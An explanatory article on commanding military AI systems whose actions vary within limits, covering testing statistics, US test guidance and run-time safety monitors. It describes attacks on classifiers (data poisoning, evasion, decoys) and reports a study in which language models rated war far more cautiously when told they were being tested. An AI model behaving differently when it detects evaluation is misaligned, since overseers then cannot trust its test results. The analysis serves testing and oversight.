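# Military command and control of AI systems that are unpredictable within bounds

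## What command and control is, and what it means for a machine to be unpredictable within bounds

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over military forces to carry out a mission. Those forces used to consist of people, animals and machines that did what an operator made them do. Armed forces now also field artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose exact actions nobody can predict, such as uncrewed aircraft that plan their own routes, weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and software agents that draft plans for a headquarters staff. Designers and commanders try to limit those actions. A system is unpredictable within bounds when nobody can say exactly what it will do next, but somebody has limited either what it can do or the chance that it will go further.

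A commander might send 20 uncrewed aircraft each day to find military vehicles in an area 10 km by 10 km. Software aboard the aircraft chooses the routes and search methods. The commander sets the area, the duration of the flights and the permitted actions, which in the simplest case are searching, photographing and reporting. Arming the aircraft and permitting them to attack the vehicles they find raises harder questions.

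### Command, control and the documents behind an operation

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It belongs to a person, never to a headquarters, and responsibility comes with it. Commanders may delegate authority, but they still answer for what their subordinates do with it. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. In practice, this involves directing and correcting the execution of orders through limits, reports and intervention.

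Not every force distinguishes command from control in this way. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the NATO definition, under which control is authority over part of the activities of subordinate or other organisations. Australian doctrine has nearly the same wording. The difference is easy to overlook among humans, but it matters for machines. Engineers can build part of what American doctrine calls control, such as a radio link or an automatic limit, but only a person can hold the authority that NATO calls control. If the radio link fails, an officer may still have the authority to recall an aircraft but no means of doing so.

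A government directs the 20 aircraft through several layers of written guidance. Doctrine is the published body of principles by which a force operates, and it guides judgment without dictating decisions. Policy directives are binding. One example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use violence. They combine military and political requirements within the limits of the law. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that they could confine an AI system to a geographical zone, a list of tasks and a time limit, and could require it to flag unexpected events. An order communicates a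 superior's instructions to a subordinate.

In the example, doctrine gives the staff the usual way to run an aerial search and report what it finds. Policy determines whether the force may fly the armed version and who must approve it. The rules of engagement allow observation and forbid attack. The day's order gives the area, the take-off and landing times, and the reason for the search. The order would give human crews most of their remaining direction, but developers provided much of it for these aircraft months earlier, when they wrote and trained the software. Vestner expects programming and operators' inputs to take over the function of orders for machines.

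### Mission command

Many Western forces say they practise mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how within set limits. Prussian reformers began working towards the idea after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had seen that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote the idea into its regulations in 1888.

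The central element is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The US Army wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it. Mission orders state the result to be achieved and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates are expected to show disciplined initiative, which American doctrine treats as a duty rather than a permission. They follow the plan until they realise that it no longer fits, then act on their own within the intent and report when they can.

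All this requires competent people who share an understanding of the situation and the purpose. It also requires mutual trust, which grows slowly through shared experience. The commander has to accept risk, which in the Army's usage means estimating it, reducing it where possible, and then acting without waiting for certainty.

The US Army uses the Sicily landings of July 1943 as one illustration. Winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby, and the most alarmed Germans reported ten times as many paratroopers as there were. The American generals knew what the groups were trying to achieve but could not have predicted that night which group would attack which target.

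Under mission command, commanders thus already work with subordinates whose exact actions no one can predict. The commander's intent sets limits on subordinates' freedom, and commanders adjust those limits as the situation requires. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing and tight control, while a pursuit leaves much more to subordinates. How much freedom commanders allow also depends on the levels of training and trust and the degree of legal or ethical ambiguity.

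Analysts disagree about how far armies actually practice mission command. Black and colleagues cite some who regard it as more myth than reality in most NATO militaries. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that when networks show a distant headquarters the same picture as a squad, senior leaders are tempted to micromanage rather than coach. This matters for comparisons between machines and trusted human subordinates, because the humans often get less trust than they should under doctrine. There is also disagreement about whether a machine can be a party to mission command at all. Hepworth and colleagues think that it can in part.

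### Where a machine's variability comes from

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* separates automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. With an autonomous aircraft, the overall activity will be predictable, but "individual actions may not be". The ministry has since withdrawn and replaced the publication, but the phrase is still a compact official description of bounded unpredictability. The description omits why individual actions vary, which matters because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

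Some variation is random, often by design. A route planner may use random numbers so that no enemy can learn its pattern. A language model that drafts plans usually picks each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same request can produce two different drafts. This kind of variation is the easiest to deal with, because engineers can run the program ten thousand times and count how often each result occurs.

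Opaque generalisation is harder to deal with. A neural network that recognises vehicles may involve no chance once trained, yet nobody can tell from its numerical weights how it will classify a scene unlike those it was trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Repeating the forest test would never have exposed the fault. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise traces unpredictable outcomes to the quality, availability and biases of data. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". That may well be right about each individual failure,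 but testers can estimate the rate of failure as long as conditions in the field resemble those of the test.

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates the question of whether a system does what people expect (predictability) from whether people can understand why it does what it does (transparency). A route planner that makes random choices can be fully transparent and still unpredictable. Conversely, Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines an opaque military system that has worked as intended across a great many test conditions, and argues that its users could reasonably call it capable and reliable without knowing how it works.

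Machines that are predictable on their own can still produce surprises when they interact. Suppose one of the 20 aircraft turns aside to look at a barn. Its neighbours shift to cover the gap, other aircraft make room for them, and a corner of the area goes unsearched for an hour. This fits a British definition of complexity used by Black and colleagues, in which small changes can have disproportionate or unpredictable effects on the whole system. Flying one aircraft at a time will not reveal such effects.

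Unpredictability also comes from the environment, which in war includes an opponent. Hepworth and colleagues count the thinking adversary among the factors that set military robotics apart from civilian work. An enemy will search for a classifier's weak spots, using decoys or jamming, or by corrupting the training data. Most uncrewed aircraft also have a procedure for losing the control link, such as circling, climbing to regain the signal or flying back to base. The procedure may be predictable, but an enemy who can jam the link can decide when it starts.

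The remaining cause of unpredictability is learning. Wood adopts a definition of AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and infers that some unpredictability will probably always remain. The definition is a poorer fit for the many networks that stop learning when their training ends and change only when somebody installs an update. Whether a system changes through learning or an update, its old test results no longer fully apply.

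### What varies, and what holds it in

Whether variation troubles a commander depends on what varies. A commander may want the aircraft to fly 20 different routes every day, because this variation in means makes the search harder to evade. If the armed version attacks a tractor instead of a missile launcher, the variation is in ends. The instruction still covers only military vehicles, but the software has misclassified the tractor as one.

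Means and ends overlap somewhat. Wood compares a Labrador trained for hunting with one trained to guide a blind person. Told to fetch, both will probably bring back the object, but the hunting dog bolts off with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Similarly, flying low over a village is a way to search, but it can also start a panic or draw fire. The list of permitted actions therefore has to restrict some means as well.

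The limits come in two kinds. A hard bound is a limit enforced by a mechanism separate from the AI, such as a monitor that turns an aircraft back at a boundary. A statistical bound is a limit known only as a probability measured in testing, such as fewer than one error in a hundred sorties.

The limits on area and duration in the example are well suited to hard bounds, because a simple device can measure position and time. A ban on attack can also be hard if the aircraft carry no weapons. "Attack only military vehicles" cannot be hard in the same way, because a monitor that enforced it would have to recognise military vehicles, which is the task at which the AI might fail. A second recogniser would only add another statistical bound. Limits on where and when a machine acts are therefore the easiest to make hard, while the limit on what it attacks, which matters most to a bystander, is usually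 statistical. Even a hard bound can fail, since a boundary monitor depends on a navigation signal that an enemy may falsify.

A statistical bound that seems tight for one sortie can also allow frequent mistakes over many. Suppose an aircraft mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in one sortie out of a hundred. With 20 sorties a day, the commander should expect such a mistake every five days on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. For the unarmed version, this means some wasted effort. For the armed one, it may mean an unintended engagement, a use of force against someone neither the commander nor the operator meant to attack. Wood holds that using a fundamentally unpredictable weapon would be impermissible under existing law, and some governments and campaigners want a new prohibition on unpredictable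 weapons.

### The comparison with human subordinates

Commanders have always relied on people whose minds they cannot inspect. Wood uses this to dispute the idea that trust in AI requires transparency, and borrows a distinction from the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether someone is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Testing can establish performance trust in a machine, but moral trust is much harder to extend to one. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that a commander may develop confidence in a machine but not mutual trust, because the machine does not trust the commander in return.

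For a routine search, confidence may be enough, but it falls short when the instructions no longer fit the situation. A lieutenant ordered to find military vehicles who comes upon army trucks full of refugees will see that this is not what the commander had in mind. A vehicle detector will count the trucks, because it has no common sense, meaning no general knowledge of the world against which to check the task. Large language models have much more of that knowledge and might well catch this case. But they can fail where a person would not, so even long experience with people is a poor guide to where they will fail.

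Discipline does not carry over to AI systems either. Soldiers answer to their commanders for how they use delegated authority, and the prospect of punishment restrains them. It cannot restrain an aircraft, so the bounds have to provide the restraint that discipline provides in a platoon. Wood observes, however, that AI systems do not make mistakes out of fear or frenzy. Wood prefers to compare them with war dogs, which handlers can train to a high standard and come to know well, but which remain opaque and may act against the handler's wishes.

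The comparison with dogs or soldiers fails in one respect, because machines can be copies of one another. Twenty soldiers will seldom all misread the same scene, since each has a different history, but 20 aircraft with the same software may. Wood also warns that a fault in one networked system can spread across many platforms. At the earlier error rate of one in a hundred, independent errors would give the commander about one false report every five days. If the errors instead come from a shared fault that a certain kind of decoy triggers on one day in a hundred, all 20 aircraft will report falsely on that day. The average number of false reports is the same in both cases, but a staff can cope with one odd report, whereas 20 matching reports appear to confirm one another.

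Because every aircraft runs a copy of the same software, one repair can also fix the whole fleet, and every flight adds evidence about how that software behaves. A month of operations yields about 600 sorties, far more than the number of decisions most commanders ever see any one lieutenant make.

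## How the bounds are measured, and how far a test result can be trusted

The limit on what an aircraft reports or attacks is usually a statistical bound, so testers have to measure it. They first decide what counts as a failure and what counts as one trial. For the 20 search aircraft, a failure here means a report that a civilian vehicle is military, and a trial means one sortie. The choice of trial greatly changes the measured failure rate. If a classifier labels 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly, an aircraft looks at 200 vehicles on each sortie, and its errors are independent of one another, about 18 per cent of sorties will include at least one error. A commander needs this rate per sortie, although an engineer can work with the rate per vehicle.

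### From a clean test to an upper limit

Suppose the test team flies 300 sorties and sees no failures. The true failure rate is probably not zero, and the team wants to know how high it could be. If the rate is p and the sorties are independent, the chance of n clean sorties in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the rate at which a clean run would take so much luck that it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

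(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean sorties, the 95 per cent upper limit is 3/300, so the team can say "below 1 per cent" but nothing stronger. To say "below 0.1 per cent", it needs 3,000 clean sorties, which would take all 20 aircraft 150 days.

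The 95 per cent describes the test method, which sometimes gives a wrong result. A system that fails once in 100 sorties still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. If 20 manufacturers each entered such a system, one would pass on average. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular aircraft's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

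A good system can also do badly in a test. An aircraft that fails on average once in 1,000 sorties has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent, and the team would need about 475 sorties with only that failure to bring the limit back to 1 per cent. The team will be tempted to call the failure a fluke and start again. Starting again is right if engineers have repaired the software, because the team then has a different system to test. If nothing has changed, repeating the test until a run has no failures makes the 95 per cent confidence level meaningless.

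Simulation allows testers to run large numbers of trials cheaply. A million simulated sorties without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but they are evidence about real flights only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause the classifier to make mistakes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main American rulebook for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires testers to check how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.

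### From one sortie to a fleet

A commander usually cares about the risk over more than one day. At a failure rate of 1 per cent per sortie, the fleet's chance of at least one failure is 18 per cent in a day and 63 per cent over five days and 100 sorties (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the five-day figure is about 10 per cent.

At a rate of 1 per cent, false reports are routine, and the staff should assign someone to check reports before anybody acts on them. At 0.1 per cent, a five-day operation will probably have none, but a month of 600 sorties has a 45 per cent chance of at least one, so the staff should consider the length of the operation as well as the rate.

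How much risk is tolerable depends on what a failure does. If the armed version attacked whatever it misidentified, it would have a 63 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle within five days. Bringing that below 1 per cent would take a failure rate of about one in 10,000 sorties, and demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 sorties without a failure, or about four years of flying. That is too long to rely on test flights alone, so the commander would need other protection, such as a hard limit on where the aircraft may fire or a person who approves each attack.

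Volume has the same effect on software in a headquarters. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary, reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. With an illustrative error rate of one target in 1,000, and errors independent of each other, the chance of at least one error in that first day would be 63 per cent.

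### When the failures come together

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. A shared fault that affects all 20 aircraft on 1 per cent of days, like the decoy fault described earlier, leaves the average the same but changes almost every other result.

| | Chance of any failure in one day | Chance of any failure in five days | Average number of failures in five days | Usual pattern |
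|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 1% of sorties | 18% | 63% | 1 | One at a time |
| Independent failures, 0.1% of sorties | 2% | 10% | 0.1 | One at a time |
| Shared fault, 1% of days | 1% | 5% | 1 | 20 at once |

If failures are independent, a commander can plan for steady small losses. Two or more aircraft will fail on less than 2 per cent of days, so a spare aircraft and a checking routine are usually enough. Sending a second aircraft to confirm a report also works well, because the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent of 1 per cent.

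A second aircraft gives no protection against a shared fault, because it will make the same mistake. The commander will see a long run of good days, probably come to rely on the fleet, and then lose all of it at once. Sensible precautions are to keep a reserve that uses different software, to avoid giving the whole fleet a task that must not fail, and to confirm important reports with a different kind of sensor or a person.

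Shared faults also undermine the test. If the team collects its 300 clean sorties by flying 20 aircraft for 15 days, it has only 15 independent chances to detect a fault that affects all the aircraft on some days and none on others. If a fault is present on 1 per cent of days, a 15-day test has an 86 per cent chance of missing it. The clean record rules out only faults present on more than about 18 per cent of days. Flying one sortie on each of 300 days would give much better evidence, but few programmes could wait that long. Varying the conditions to try to provoke the fault is quicker.

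Real fleets presumably have some failures of each kind, and testers cannot tell the proportions from a single failure rate. If they record the day, place and conditions of every failure, they can at least see whether failures cluster.

### Why a measured bound lapses

A failure rate is an average over the conditions of the test. Suppose the team flew 290 of its 300 sorties over bare farmland and 10 over snow. "Below 1 per cent" holds for that mixture. If every sortie in winter is over snow, only the 10 clean snow trials are relevant, and they support an upper limit of about 26 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30 per cent, but it is too rough for so few trials.) The aircraft may be excellent over snow, but 10 trials are too few to show it.

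The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security, distinguishes reliability from robustness. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness means maintaining performance across varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The 290 flights over farmland measured reliability in that setting but did little to test robustness.

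A test result can become misleading when the mix of targets changes, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. In an area near the front with 500 of each, it flags 450 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so nearly every report is right. In a rear district with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it flags 9 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. A commander who had learned to trust the reports near the front would be wrong more often than right when relying on them in the rear.

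The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate with its performance in operations. The Defense Department's manual addresses this in part by having testers measure how the test data differ from the training data and from the environment where the system will operate. After the system is fielded, testers must also help detect data drift, the gradual change of inputs away from those used in testing.

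Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for conditions that the tests left out. If only one paint pattern in a million fools the classifier, random testing may never find it. An enemy who does find it will put it on every vehicle, and the failure rate may jump from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in an afternoon. The rule of three does not account for this, because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases.

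The manual therefore requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI. These include data poisoning, which corrupts training or testing data, and evasion, which uses inputs that deceive the finished system. Testers must also try to get information out of the system by querying it, which is called interrogation, and to extract information from its data. An enemy who recovers a crashed aircraft could show its classifier thousands of images in a workshop, then use only the successful tricks in battle.

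Attack tests rarely produce a failure rate that a commander can use, but they can show how much effort an attack takes, for instance that four specialists with a copy of the classifier needed nine days to find a working decoy. That suggests how soon to expect trouble after the enemy captures an aircraft. A tighter bound takes longer to establish, which gives the enemy more time to change tactics before the test ends. Supporting a 0.1 per cent limit takes 150 days, and the tactics used in the test could easily be out of date by then.

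### What American test guidance requires

Under *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, developers train a model on training data, tune it with validation data, and share a test set with the government's testers. The testers must also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must represent expected operations, share no items with the other sets, and include examples unlike the training data. It is kept secret because developers who know the test items can, even without meaning to, build a model that handles those items and little else.

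Test plans have to address conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", including data poisoning and hallucinations. They also have to allow for chance in training. Training a network twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result for one does not automatically apply to the other. Testers examine how the trained model works with the rest of the system, and whether users can predict its actions and notice when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Programme managers must set criteria for retesting after fielding.

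The manual's closest equivalent to a written bound is the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, limitations and measured performance under various conditions. But the manual sets no acceptable failure rate, sample size or confidence level. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that each armed service decides these for itself. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, gives the example of an engine-monitoring AI that the Air Force has certified. If the Navy wanted it for ship turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney accepts that different uses need different tests. But a joint commander may have one system that its service certified after 300 trials and another that a different service certified after 3,000.

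Other guidance covers developmental testing, the earlier stage in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. It includes the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a separate one on autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense (2025) finished that September. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals under the department's new name, includes no successor to the operational manual. The latest entry on the list is dated July 10, 2026.

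More standards for testing military AI may be coming. According to Courtney, Congress ordered the department to form a team by June 2026 to write a common framework with performance standards and testing procedures. The White House memorandum, issued that month, gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and parts of those methods may stay classified. It also called for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

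Guidance also needs people to apply it. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number had recovered to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some left it for ordinary reasons such as completed tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise. It identified a greater risk that fielded weapons would have undocumented shortfalls, but did not confirm a case.

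Monitoring systems after fielding would reveal when a bound no longer holds, but it is also uncertain whether this will happen. In October 2026 the same auditors published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

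The department's current approach to autonomous systems puts more weight on use in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers a letter of October 19, 2026, in which two officials promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The department will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in quantity. Combat provides realistic conditions, including an enemy, but it is a poor place to discover a failure rate. Each failure does its harm before it can be counted, and units under fire may not record the uneventful sorties, which are needed to calculate the rate.

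### Language models given the same crisis twice

*DoD Manual 5000.101* concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. But the secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The formal rules for operational testing are therefore least developed for staff agents, the systems that forces are adopting fastest. Academic experiments fill a little of this gap.

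Early war games with language models, in 2024, mostly tested whether the models escalate. In one that *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, models acted for countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, chose from 27 preset actions, and tended to escalate suddenly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a more elaborate set of 21 simulated nuclear crises among three models, with over 300 turns, in which a model could announce one action and take another. Games like these show how models reason against an opponent, but each pair of rival models played only six games, in differing scenarios. Even if those six were comparable trials, a behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in up to 39 per cent of games.

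Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) made repeatability one of the main subjects of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five courses of action: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

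All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, since every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Agreement also depended heavily on the subject. On whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed 99 per cent of the time.

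Some of the disagreement could have come from shuffling the order of the options on each run, although the researchers found that the models' preference for particular positions was small in the escalation scenarios. They also let the models choose words at random in the usual way, and a less random setting would probably have produced more agreement. But five runs can also make a model look steadier than it is. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of choosing an alarming option on each run, five runs will miss it about a third of the time.

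Jensen and colleagues gathered no human answers, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a group of officers would agree more often. Consistency also does not imply restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. A staff officer could still request the same recommendation several times and avoid relying on any single answer if the answers vary widely. The officer would still have to judge whether answers that agree are right.

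Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that models answer differently when told they are being tested, a problem that repeating the test more times cannot fix. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, ten times each. They then repeated the ratings with this sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, with a drop in all 20 models. One version of Gemini fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

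The reasons behind the ratings also changed. Probability of success had the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was added, civilian casualties had the strongest influence on 12. The size of the effect may differ in a headquarters, because the scenarios were bare lists of "high" and "low" factors and real evaluations are seldom announced so bluntly. Chupilkin also stresses that the result does not establish deception. It does undermine the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. If a model has recognised a test, three hundred answers without a failure put a limit only on its failure rate in tests. Testers can reduce the problem by disguising some trials as ordinary work and comparing the results.

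### Writing a bound that a commander can use

A usable bound needs a rate, the conditions under which it holds, the confidence behind it and an expiry. For the search aircraft it might read as follows:

- **Rate:** fewer than 1 sortie in 100 reports a civilian vehicle as military.
- **Conditions:** daylight, farmland without snow, the current software version, no known decoys.
- **Confidence:** 95 per cent, from 300 sorties without a failure, flown on 60 different days at three sites. For faults that affect the whole fleet at once, the 60 days support only "fewer than 5 days in 100".
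- **Expiry:** September 30, or earlier if snow falls, the software changes, the enemy uses a new decoy, or three false reports occur in a block of 50 sorties.

The last trigger is calculated the same way as the rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent and failures were independent, three or more false reports in 50 sorties would happen only about 1.4 per cent of the time. When it does happen, the more likely explanation is that conditions have changed or the test missed something. With 20 aircraft, the staff would get that warning within three days.

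The American paperwork already covers much of this information, but the manual splits it between documents. Performance and intended use go on the model card, while the monitoring plan and the criteria for new tests go in other documents written for testers and programme managers. The commander needs it all in one place, expressed in sorties and days. For a language model that drafts plans, the conditions would also have to include the settings, the types of request, the number of repetitions and whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested.

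When a bound expires, the commander no longer has a measured rate and can't assume that the new rate is close to the old one. If snow falls on the search area, for example, the commander might confine flights to the valleys that are still clear, have a person check every image before anyone acts on it, or fly anyway and treat the first weeks as a new test. Any of these may be reasonable, as long as the order no longer relies on the old figure of "below 1 per cent".

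## How the bounds are enforced while the system operates

A commander can use a measured failure rate to plan, but stopping an aircraft that is about to cross a border takes mechanisms that act during the flight. For the armed version of the 20 search aircraft, these mechanisms would limit where and when each aircraft flies, what it may attack and whether it may fire at all. They would also determine what it does when the radio link fails and how somebody shuts it down. Only some of these limits hold whatever the AI does, because the rest depend on its judgments being correct.

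### Area and time

The commander sets the area and time window in the day's order, and the staff enter them as coordinates and clock times. A small program, separate from the search software, checks the aircraft's position and clock against these limits. When the aircraft comes too close to the edge of the area, the program turns it back. When the time window ends, the program locks the weapons and sends the aircraft home.

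Both limits can fail even when the AI works perfectly. An enemy can falsify the navigation signal, an officer can mistype a coordinate, or the front can move after take-off, leaving friendly troops inside the boundary. A missile launched just inside the edge of the flying area may also land outside it, so the staff have to make the firing area smaller than the flying area.

A program that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary has to predict when the aircraft will cross it, because a program that only checked which side the aircraft was on would always act too late. An aircraft that flies at 30 metres a second and banks at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 160 metres. If the program takes a second to react, it has to start reacting about 190 metres from the boundary.

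### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain it in a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. An untrusted primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the flying. A much simpler monitor sits between that controller and the aircraft's control surfaces, and the two repeat the following cycle many times a second:

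1. The primary controller proposes an action, such as a roll to the left.
2. The monitor uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict where the action would lead.
3. It checks whether the aircraft could still reach safety from there, without breaking a limit, by flying a manoeuvre that engineers have prepared in advance.
4. If so, the action goes through unchanged.
5. If not, a trusted backup controller takes over and flies the prepared manoeuvre.

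A useful monitor keeps the system out of every situation from which crossing a limit is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot stop it in time.

The monitor does not need information about why the primary controller commands a left turn. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup once and leave them unchanged when someone retrains the neural network. This makes the method attractive for systems whose actions nobody can predict, although Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller.

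The US Air Force has used the method to protect human pilots since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

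The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If the search aircraft's monitor ignores a tailwind of 10 metres a second, the aircraft will drift about 100 metres over the line, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Engineers could keep the fleet out of a 300-metre strip along the inside edge of the whole box, but that would remove 12 per cent of the search area. A monitor that predicts the wind's effect needs the extra room only when an aircraft is heading for the edge.

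### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The best-documented military case is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In December 2022 the school and its partners began letting machine-learning agents fly it. AI agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five in earlier simulations, but according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

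The aircraft's main protection was a system of "safety trips" that predated the agents. According to The Air Current, the system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

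The developers also trained the agents to respect limits, so that the trips would activate less often. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that these limits covered the flight envelope, collisions, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

With the trips in place, the teams could change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported after the first 12 flights that its team could fly an agent, update it with the new data and fly it again within hours. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). A team that relied on a statistical bound would have had to start counting again after each change.

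In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over. This is good evidence for the combination of agents, automatic trips and safety pilots, but weaker evidence for the agents alone, because they kept changing and the result does not show how often the trips disconnected them. An uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot to take control after a trip, so its backup would have to be able to bring it home.

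Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the same aircraft in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly to the backup, it mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have left if the backup took over now, and β is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the boundary, h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup flies alone. The pilot and the backup have equal weight when βh is about 0.7. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees.

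Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot deliberately tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence, a map boundary enforced by software. The aircraft crossed none of these limits. When the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g because the designers had modeled the machinery that carries out the commands too simply. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept trying to cross them, and near the floor the monitor that enforces the limits began to intervene earlier than necessary. The designers could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

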